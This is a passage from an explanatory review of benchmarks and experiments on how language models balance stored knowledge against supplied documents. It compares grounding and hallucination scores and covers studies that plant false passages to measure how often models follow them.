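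Some pairs of models changed places when the article was supplied. On the open-ended questions, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was ahead of Llama-3.2-3B without the article, 9.0% to 5.2%, but behind with it, 75.2% to 86.6%. On multiple choice, Phi-4-mini was ahead both with and without the article. The open-ended grader checks whether the first line of the response matches the reference phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so a model that finds the right fact but puts it in a sentence can be marked wrong. Phi-4-mini's drop in the open-ended ranking may therefore have more to do with how it phrases answers than with how well it reads the article.

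Such reversals are also less common in OKBench than the FACTS results would suggest. For the 24 models on the open-ended questions, the rank correlation between the two settings works out to about 0.77, and about 0.72 without the three smallest models. The range of models tested can explain the difference from FACTS. Li and colleagues tested models from half a billion weights to more than 70 billion, and size helps with both recall and reading. Cheng and colleagues compared leading commercial models, which are closer in general ability, so more specific differences can decide their order.

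When Li and colleagues replaced the source article with search results from the day's news, the choice of search method mattered more than the choice among the larger models. Gemma-3-27B scored 95.3% when given the top three results from BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It scored 77.2% with results from DPR, a vector-comparison method trained on older question sets. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about an eighteenth of the weights, scored 86.0% with BM25. A product built on the smaller model could therefore easily outrank one built on the larger model if it used a better search method.

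### Keeping to the source in a summary

Summarization tests reading without asking a question. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems and tools for detecting hallucinations, has ranked models on it since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced its test because the best models' scores had bunched together. The new test has about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, ranging from news stories to a technical manual for a processor. The prompt instructs the model to use only the passage, not its own knowledge, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara reports refusals separately, and its top-25 list excludes models that completed fewer than 95% of the summaries.

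Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had just been released with the highest closed-book accuracy of any model then on the market, but its rate was 13.6% and it ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%, although DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked near the top.

The leaderboard measures a narrow skill. A model that copied sentences from the article would score very well, and a detector can mistake a loose but accurate paraphrase for an invented claim. Vectara also sells the detector that produces the scores, so an independent check matters more than usual.

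Vectara's researchers had already described weaknesses in such detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which replaces the detector with a general language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt includes examples of hallucinations that people have marked, and the method covers question answering and data-to-text generation as well as summaries. On FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, the average of its accuracy on sound and on hallucinated summaries. It tended to miss hallucinations and often passed summaries whose unsupported additions the annotators had labelled as benign.

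The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for 12 models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%. The rate was 15.9% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The two Gemini models also took the first two places on FACTS Grounding, which uses different documents and judges, so their strength at keeping to a source is one of the better-supported findings about that generation of models. The evidence on GPT-5 is less settled, because two tests of grounding can rank the same model quite differently. It came third on FACTS Grounding but had a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard.

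### Testing the explanations

When most models get nearly everything right, their scores bunch together, and chance and small quirks decide the order. On OKBench's multiple-choice version, 13 of the 26 models scored between 95% and 97.3% with the article, and each score has a margin of error of nearly one point. GPT-4o and o1-mini were 28 points apart without the article and 0.3 apart with it. Scores also bunched on FACTS Search, though well below the maximum, with nine of the 15 models between 60% and 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13th, but four more points would have made it 7th or 8th. Bunching explains many of the smaller changes in rank, but not the results on FACTS Grounding, where o3 scored 18 points less than Grok 4 and 33 less than GPT-5.

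A model that declines to answer when unsure loses accuracy on a closed-book test, and it may recover that accuracy once it can look things up. This fits GPT-5 mini, which declined 68% of the Parametric questions and 23% of the Search questions. It doesn't fit Claude 4.5 Opus, which declined 14% of the Parametric questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have been about 45%, still below GPT-4.1's 51.5%.

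Abstention clearly isn't enough to account for the changes in ranking. If it were the main cause, the Parametric and Search rankings should agree better when only attempted questions count. But across all 15 models, replacing accuracy with attempted accuracy lowers the correlation between Parametric and Search from 0.23 to about −0.03. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, had the highest attempted accuracy on Search, 89.7%, but only the tenth highest on Parametric, 42.2%. Attempted accuracy is an imperfect measure, since the questions it excludes depend on which ones each model left unanswered.

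OKBench tests recall and reading with the same questions, so it offers fairly direct evidence that the two improve at different rates as models grow. With the article supplied, accuracy rose from 59% for Gemma-3-1B to 94% for Gemma-3-4B, and increasing the size to 27 billion weights added only two points. Without the article, going from 4 to 27 billion weights added ten points. A small model can therefore read news articles almost as well as a large one while storing far less knowledge.

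*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, found a similar separation. It scored 37 models separately on avoiding factual errors and on staying faithful to the prompt. Grok 3 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar scores for avoiding factual errors (36 and 33) but were 28 points apart on faithfulness (84 and 56).

"Reading" involves more than one skill. On FACTS Search, a model has to choose queries, notice when a result doesn't help, and combine facts from several pages. On FACTS Grounding, it has to write several paragraphs without adding anything that isn't in the document. A model could be good at finding a boxer's date of birth but bad at leaving out what it already knows about boxing. This seems to be the case for o3, which scored 74.8% on FACTS Search and 36.2% on FACTS Grounding.

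FACTS Grounding fails a response that adds correct information missing from the supplied document, such as a drug's side effects, and Vectara's prompt also forbids such additions. Across the full set of models, scores on FACTS Parametric and Grounding have a weak positive correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was second on Parametric and first on Grounding, while o4-mini was near the bottom on both. If models that know more did worse on Grounding because they made more such additions, we would expect a negative correlation. Gemini 3 Pro does fit that explanation, since it gained on Parametric and lost on Grounding.

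The rule may still matter for particular models, especially those that elaborate freely. Settling the question would require counting how many unsupported claims are true. Neither FACTS nor Vectara publishes such a count, so a low grounding score may reflect helpful additions, inventions or both.

**Questions and judges that favour some models.** Google built FACTS partly with its own models. For Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search drafted the reference answers. The builders dropped every question that any of five open-weight models answered correctly without search, and three people checked each remaining question. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final answers. The ranking stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 as graders, so grading bias is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead. Gemini 3 Pro's first place is also consistent with its accuracy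 on AA-Omniscience, which a different company built.

The choice of questions is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-5 beat Claude 4.1 Opus by 23 points on FACTS Parametric but by only 3 on the original AA-Omniscience, whose questions cover professional facts instead of popular ones. Much of Claude's low rank when answering from memory may come from the kind of facts that FACTS tests.

The filtering of Search questions put Gemini models at a disadvantage. The people who wrote one group of questions made sure that Gemini 1.5 couldn't answer them even with search. For another group, the builders removed any question Gemini could answer with ordinary search tools. Finally, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, so Flash could answer almost none of the remaining questions from memory, while other models might still know some of the answers.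 Flash came last on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th. These two models pull the correlation between Search and Grounding down to 0.04, so the filtering may partly explain why it is so low.

For Grounding, judges may prefer responses from their own family, and the judges' own models came second and third. The FaithJudge results weaken this explanation for Gemini, because an OpenAI model did the judging there and still put the Gemini 2.5 models first. Ordinary judging errors are probably a bigger problem than this bias. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and their figures imply that people found 68 of these ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 grounded responses. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. Such errors would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order if they were equally common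 for every model, but the order could also change if a judge were harsher on one model's style of writing.

Of the five explanations, the difference in skills has the most support, and closely spaced scores explain many of the smaller changes in rank. The other three matter for particular models. But all five were reached after the results were known, from tests that differ in several ways at once.

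### Comparing models on matched evidence

A fairer comparison would change only the evidence and hold everything else fixed. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, sets out a procedure for this. The same model answers the same questions under four conditions:

- *No evidence*: the question alone.
- *Full context*: all the passages, including irrelevant ones.
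- *Retrieved evidence*: a few chunks that a search method picks from those passages.
- *Oracle evidence*: only the passages that contain the answer.

The instructions, the scoring and the model's settings stay the same throughout. If $S_{\text{no}}$ is the score with no evidence, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ the score with oracle evidence, and $S_c$ the score in the condition of interest, then

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

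is the share of the possible benefit that the model actually obtained. Xia gives an example of why the baseline matters. Two systems may both score 0.60 with documents, but if one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50, the documents did far more for the first.

Xia ran the procedure on five open-weight models with between 8 and 24 billion weights. One of the question sets, adapted from 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 500 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure, from 0 to 1, how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer. The last column is $R_c$ for the full context. Xia calculates it within groups of similar questions and then averages the groups, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

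| Model | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle | Share of benefit obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.314 | 0.537 | 0.395 | 0.783 | 0.369 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.472 | 0.361 | 0.725 | 0.371 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.278 | 0.625 | 0.409 | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.274 | 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.735 | 0.534 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 | 0.610 |

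The order changes here even though the questions, prompts and scoring stay the same. Gemma3-12B is first without evidence and fourth with the full context. Qwen2.5-14B is last by a wide margin without evidence and third with the full context, from which it gained the largest share of the possible benefit. Its lead of 0.012 over Gemma3-12B with the full context is too small to matter, but without evidence it was 0.128 behind. Neither different questions nor a ceiling effect can explain the change. The result supports the view that recall and reading are partly separate skills, though five mid-sized models are weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

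The models' scores with retrieved text lie much closer together than their scores with the full context. Xia's basic search method matched words and returned three chunks, and it often missed one of the facts that a question needed. When all the models lack the same fact, better reading raises a model's score less. Returning 16 chunks with a stronger method raised Gemma3-12B's score from 0.395 to 0.482, still below its 0.537 with the full context. The ranking therefore depends on which documents the models are given, and a tester who reports only one condition can't tell whether a low score comes from poor reading or poor search.

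The ratio has no useful meaning when a model does as well without evidence as with it. On 200 questions adapted from another set, HotpotQA, this was true of 9 or 10 of the 38 question groups for each of the three models in Xia's main comparison. These groups were all comparison questions, on which the models already scored around 0.70 to 0.78 with no evidence. A question about which of two things came first, for instance, is easy to guess. Xia leaves these groups out of the ratio and reports the plain scores alongside it.

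Before testers conclude that a model ignored a passage, they need to confirm that the whole passage reached it. In Xia's tests on artificial documents, the share of the benefit that the two Qwen models obtained from the full text was close to 1 at 4,000 tokens, 0.6 at 8,000, 0.3 at 16,000 and about 0.15 at 32,000. At 32,000, they found almost nothing unless the evidence was in the last fifth of the text. Xia attributes this to difficulty in locating evidence in long inputs, and reports a context window of 32,768 tokens. But the share falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the text's length, which would also happen if the software passed on only the last 5,000 tokens or so. The Wikipedia question sets would probably be unaffected because their texts are much shorter.

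FACTS already has most of the material for a matched comparison of leading models. Every Parametric question comes with a Wikipedia page that supports the answer. The same models could answer the same questions again with that page in the prompt, and once more with the search tool. Different questions could then no longer explain a change in rank.

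## Experiments that plant a false passage

Tests that give a model the right document measure how much it gains from reading, but not what it does when a document contradicts its stored answer. Real contradictions are hard to collect in large numbers, so researchers create them with the procedure used to measure the follow rate. Suppose a model is asked, without any document, which country the United States fought in World War I, and it answers "Germany". The researchers write a passage stating that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, put it in the prompt and ask again. They repeat this for many questions and count how often the model gives its stored answer, the passage's answer or something else.

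Instead of the follow rate, many papers report the *memorisation ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that give the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute from the passage. The ratio excludes responses that give neither answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compares the ratio with a "susceptibility score" and notes that the ratio can mislead when the model may never have known the original answer.

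### One swapped name

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ratio and is the source of the Taiwan example. The researchers trained T5 further to answer Natural Questions items with one retrieved passage each. A program then replaced every occurrence of the answer in a passage with a random name of the same type. The researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the *original* passage, so their first step was not closed-book. Still, a model that writes "Germany" after the word has been removed from the passage must be drawing on its weights.

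The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. The memory that competed with the passage therefore consisted largely of answers that T5 had learned while training on this task, so it is a poor stand-in for the broad knowledge of a current chat model.

The ratio also leaves out responses that gave neither answer. In the 27.1% group, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time, the passage's answer 47% of the time, and neither 36% of the time. For instance, when the altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". A reader who sees only the 27% ratio might wrongly conclude that the model followed the passage 73% of the time.

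Larger models relied more on memory. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

### A hundred passages

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the name swap and found almost no reliance on memory. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), also used T5 but could combine up to 100 retrieved passages when writing an answer. They swapped the name in every passage that contained it. With 100 passages, the memorisation ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

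Chen and colleagues also varied the number of passages in training and at test time separately. Their results suggest an explanation other than 100 passages simply outweighing the model's memory.

| Passages per question in training | Passages at test time | $M_R$, Natural Questions | $M_R$, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
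| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

A model trained with 100 passages rarely answered from memory, even when it received only one passage at test time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of retrieval during training. A set of 100 passages contained the right answer nearly 90% of the time, so the model could usually copy it. A single retrieved passage contained the answer less than half of the time, so a model trained with one passage had to learn to answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that T5 relied on memory more when the passages it trained with were less relevant.

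When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with another name in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% of the time on Natural Questions. They conclude that the model again used its stored knowledge, this time to choose between conflicting passages. That is plausible, but the model may also have favoured the unaltered passages because they were more coherent, whereas the altered ones put a random name among details about the original. The bias towards the original answer did shrink when the alternative was more realistic, such as an answer from an outdated copy of Wikipedia.

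### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, examined whether the earlier results were due to the clumsiness of passages made by swapping names. They tested eight chat models from 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on questions from PopQA and from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning.

The researchers asked each model for an answer and for a paragraph of background supporting it. ChatGPT then wrote a passage arguing for a different answer. One such passage claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing an official website and a royal palace as evidence. If the model's own answer was wrong, the new passage argued for the correct one, so not every planted passage was false. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also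 gave each model its own background paragraph and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since its stored answer was evidently not firm.

When the researchers swapped only a name in a passage, the chat models often kept their stored answers, as T5 had. For example, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." after reading a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. When the same models read a fluent false passage, they mostly adopted its answer. Because both tests used the same models, this comparison is the best evidence that coherence matters.

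Xie and colleagues then put passages for both answers into one prompt. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA by the number of passages for and against the stored answer.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
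| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |

The models generally gave the answer that most of the passages supported, but GPT-4 kept its stored answer half of the time when one passage supported it and two opposed it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Part of it may come from the design, because each model wrote the passages supporting its own answer, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing ones. Only for ChatGPT did the same model write both, and it kept its stored answer in only 43% of cases when there was one passage on each side.

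A further test with ChatGPT is stronger evidence of the bias. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT's choice of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage the same way barely changed its choices. The argument around an answer therefore mattered mainly when the answer contradicted what the model had stored.

The order of the passages also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied between models. Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. ChatGPT was slightly more likely to follow whichever passage came first, and order made almost no difference to GPT-4.

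### Implausible values and confident answers

If a test contained only false passages, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore included questions on which the model's memory was wrong and the document was right. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a source document, and changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and years moved by up to a century. Where the correct answer was Miami, the substitutes were Fort Lauderdale, an invented city called Marisole, and "Miameme".

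| Model | Memory right, document wrong: kept memory | Memory right, document wrong: followed document | Memory wrong, document right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

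These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both accepted about 90% of the correct documents, but GPT-4o adopted false values almost twice as often. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from false ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. Measuring only how often the models followed false passages could not have distinguished between these explanations.

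All the models followed the document less as its value moved further from the truth. Longpre and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this in 2021, when they replaced a date or number with a word of the wrong type, such as an organisation's name. T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions with familiar answers.

A model's confidence in its stored answer had a separate effect. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer, for the three models whose token probabilities were available. The more probable the stored answer, the less often the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. At −0.45, the follow rate falls by 4.5 percentage points when the stored answer's probability rises by 10 points.

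They also used this signal to choose between the answers with and without the document. They ranked each answer's probability against others of the same kind and chose the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it wrongly kept its stored answer over a correct document about four times as often as before.

### How the findings fit together

Several of the apparent contradictions come from differences in what the researchers planted. A passage with a swapped name still contains clues to the original answer, unlike a fluently written false passage. A model also has more reason to reject a document with an absurd value than one with a slightly wrong value. Well-known facts are harder to override than obscure ones. When GPT-4 was given passages supporting both its stored answer and a conflicting one, its memorisation ratio reached 80% on the most popular PopQA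 questions.

Adding a second passage with the same false answer makes a model more likely to give that answer, while adding documents without it can make the model less likely to do so. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false value 38% of the time, down from 58%.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, also attributes the gap between Longpre's results and Xie's to coherence, and adds that experiments differ in their tasks and in whether the prompt mentions the model's earlier answer. The paper is useful, but two details need correcting. It reports that Longpre's models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, but T5 *followed* it 47% of the time on the questions with familiar answers. It also attributes Chen's low ratios to the number of passages, although training with many passages lowered the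 ratio even when the model saw only one at test time.

### Passages that don't answer the question

A passage can interfere with a model's memory without contradicting it. To measure this, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, EchoQA, in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. For each of six models, they collected facts the model could recall without documents. Then they asked about the same facts with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. For example, if the question was about someone's occupation, the documents described other people's occupations. The questions were multiple choice with an "unknown" option, and the researchers instructed the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge.

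On facts from PopQA, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen2-7B 81%, even though each had already answered the same questions correctly. The reasoning model o1 chose it 6% of the time. The other models could still recall the facts, since all six chose "unknown" less than 5% of the time when told to write out what they knew first.

Xie and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023. With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave an answer taken from the irrelevant passage 92% of the time. ChatGPT's behaviour is easier to defend, because Xie and colleagues expected a model to abstain when the evidence supported no answer. EchoQA's result is stronger evidence of a failure, because its prompt explicitly allowed the use of memory.

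EchoQA also included questions that needed one fact from the passage and one from memory. For example, the passage might give the planet where an invented person was born, and the question would ask for that planet's shape. On a set about invented animals, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no passage and 63% with one, although the passage supplied the fact that the model couldn't have known. Cheng, Pan and colleagues read 200 cases in which the model answered correctly without the passage but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the passage and the answer options, and in some responses it said there wasn't enough information. Without the passage, it often worked out an answer from the invented name, for example by reasoning that a "dogcat" probably resembles a dog and a cat.

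On the same set, however, o1 chose "unknown" less often with the passage (46%) than without it (66%). EchoQA shows that an irrelevant or incomplete passage can suppress stored knowledge, but o1's results suggest that later reasoning models may not behave like GPT-4o.

### Thirty-one open models

In September 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues returned to the simplest design and varied one factor at a time. In their standard prompt, they state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They ran 47,299 such prompts about capitals, along with smaller sets on sports, authors, company founders, headquarters and official languages. They tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights, from two older families (GPT-2 and Pythia) and two newer ones (Qwen3 and Ministral-3).

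Coherence had the most consistent effect. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, the follow rate rose for every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, it rose from 39% to 97%. Of the 31 models, 28 followed the fluent passage 82% to 97% of the time, and the other three, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, followed it 71% to 76% of the time.

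Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, as in Longpre's experiment. How often a country's name appears in ordinary text affected this rate for many models but not all. Pythia-12B gave the stored capital for 11% of prompts about the least common countries and 75% of those about the most common. Qwen3-14B gave it for no more than about 2% in any group. Rates that low could hide an effect of popularity, but the model's base version stayed between 21% and 32% and showed no upward trend either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that either Qwen3 trained on enough text to firmly store the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries, or their word-frequency list doesn't reflect its training data.

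The wording of the prompt could reverse a result. Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital 0% of the time when asked the standard question, but 95% of the time when the prompt instead followed the same false sentence with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have concluded either that the model depends wholly on the passage or that it is almost immune to it.

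Unrelated text also had large and inconsistent effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. Pythia-2.8B's follow rate rose from 29% to 93%, but that of the 3-billion-weight Ministral-3 base model fell by 39 percentage points. Repeating the false sentence once brought every Pythia model's follow rate to between 85% and 97%.

They also changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* London. The smallest Pythia still favoured London over the true capital 97% of the time, while Pythia-12B's rate dropped from 51% to 9%. Chen and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2022 with FiD, which still gave an answer 71% of the time after they negated every sentence supporting it. Some of what these experiments count as following a passage is therefore just copying a name from it.

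Training after the base stage affected model families differently. Averaged over the six subjects, it lowered the share of stored answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. The test conditions were unusual, however, because the researchers gave every model plain text without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and read only the first ten tokens of each response. The reasoning models had no chance to reason, so their results are weak evidence of how they would answer in normal use.

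### Limits of the method

Nearly all of these passages are invented, and they contain errors far more often than ordinary search results do. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates they report don't represent how often models go wrong in practice. A planted passage also usually lacks the date, publisher and surrounding pages that could help a model judge it. The substitution itself may also fail. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the swapped-in name was the natural answer to the question in only 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% for the original answer in the unaltered ones.

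The answers in these experiments are mostly a name, a number or a choice from a short list. In a normal conversation, a model could say that the document gives London as Poland's capital but that the capital is actually Warsaw. A multiple-choice test doesn't allow that response, and a program that searches for one of the two names may score it incorrectly.

The questions lean towards facts that have a Wikipedia entry and that the model already knows. Xie and colleagues started with 14,267 PopQA questions and, after their checks, kept 9,544 for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Many of the questions concern facts that rarely change, such as a capital or the director of a film, whereas people most need an up-to-date document for facts that do change. Augenstein reports that changeable facts are harder to override, and that whether a fact changes over time predicts a passage's persuasive effect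 better than the fact's popularity does.

Researchers also disagree about which answer should count as a success. Longpre and colleagues treated the stored answer as a failure to read. Xie and colleagues described models that adopted a false answer as easily deceived, although their prompt had told the models to answer from the passage. Repeating a false claim is correct if the user asked what the document says, as with a summary of the outdated World Cup article. A question placed below a passage with no other instructions doesn't show whether the user wants the passage's answer or the true one.

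## The same contradiction put to five model families

A prompt can state which source the user wants the model to follow. In May 2026 Jeripity Venkata kept the false passages fixed, changed the prompt around them, and tested one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. The Llama and DeepSeek models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other three are closed.

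The 450 questions came from PopQA, with 150 in each of three groups based on the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Subjects in the obscure group had 27 to 373 views, those in the middle group 379 to 2,864, and those in the famous group 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer at random from other answers of the same kind and wrote a one-sentence passage around it. One question in the obscure group is who directed the film *Supercock*. The right answer is Gus Trikonis, but the passage names David Nutter.

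| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone |
| Lone passage | The false sentence, then the question |
| Reminder | "You said", the model's closed-book answer and "Now:", then the false sentence and the question |
| Earlier reply | The question, with the model's closed-book answer entered as its own reply, then a new message: "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question again |
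| Document only | "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question", an order not to use prior knowledge, the false sentence and the question |
| Own knowledge | "Use your own knowledge, not the document", a warning that the document may contain errors, the false sentence and the question |

The last two conditions used 100 of the 450 questions. The others used all 450, except the earlier-reply condition, from which Jeripity Venkata dropped six.

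### Follow rates in each condition

The table gives closed-book accuracy and then the follow rate in each condition, in percent. The last two columns leave out responses that matched neither the passage's answer nor the stored one.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Lone passage | Reminder | Earlier reply | Document only | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
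| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

A single false sentence nearly always changed the answer, except with Llama on famous facts, where the model followed the sentence 72% of the time. Jeripity Venkata read the 60 cases in which Llama kept its stored answer. In most of them the stored answer was correct, and in a few the random substitution had produced an absurd claim, such as that an ancient Assyrian king was the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

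Fame mattered more once the model's own answer was part of the conversation. These are the follow rates in the earlier-reply condition:

| Model | Obscure facts | Middle group | Famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

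To measure the effect of fame without cutting it into three groups, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha + \beta \log(v+1).$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model follows the false sentence and $v$ is the subject's monthly page views. The slope $\beta$ ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, so each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%. The estimate for Gemini is fragile because it lost statistical significance when answers that matched neither source were counted as a separate outcome.

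GPT-5.5's follow rate was 71.0% on famous facts and 94.6% on obscure ones, so it did not follow the contradiction in more than a quarter of the famous cases. In discussing these results, Jeripity Venkata mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for famous facts and concludes that a fluent false sentence about the director of *Interstellar* would almost certainly override the model's stored knowledge.

The study also tested whether facts that change are harder to override, as Marjanović and colleagues had reported in *DynamicQA* (2024). Jeripity Venkata counted how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry and found that, after controlling for popularity, the count didn't predict how hard a fact was to override. This is a weak test because PopQA mostly asks about directors, authors and genres, which don't change, and an edit to a film's entry rarely concerns its director.

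### Knowing more without resisting more

Within most of these models, famous facts were harder to override than obscure ones. In the earlier-reply results, however, models with more stored knowledge were not consistently harder to override than models with less. GPT-5.5 had the highest closed-book accuracy but followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time, while DeepSeek had the lowest accuracy and the lowest follow rate. Llama and Gemini differed by three points in accuracy but by more than 23 points in follow rate.

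DeepSeek's follow rate was low partly because many of its answers matched neither the passage nor its stored answer. In the earlier-reply condition, these made up 25.5% of its answers, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other models. DeepSeek therefore kept its stored answer only about 21% of the time. Llama must have kept its stored answer on 22% to 27% of the questions, at least as often as DeepSeek, although its follow rate was 19 points higher. Some of DeepSeek's unmatched answers may be scoring errors, since the program compared only words of six letters or more and could miss a short surname.

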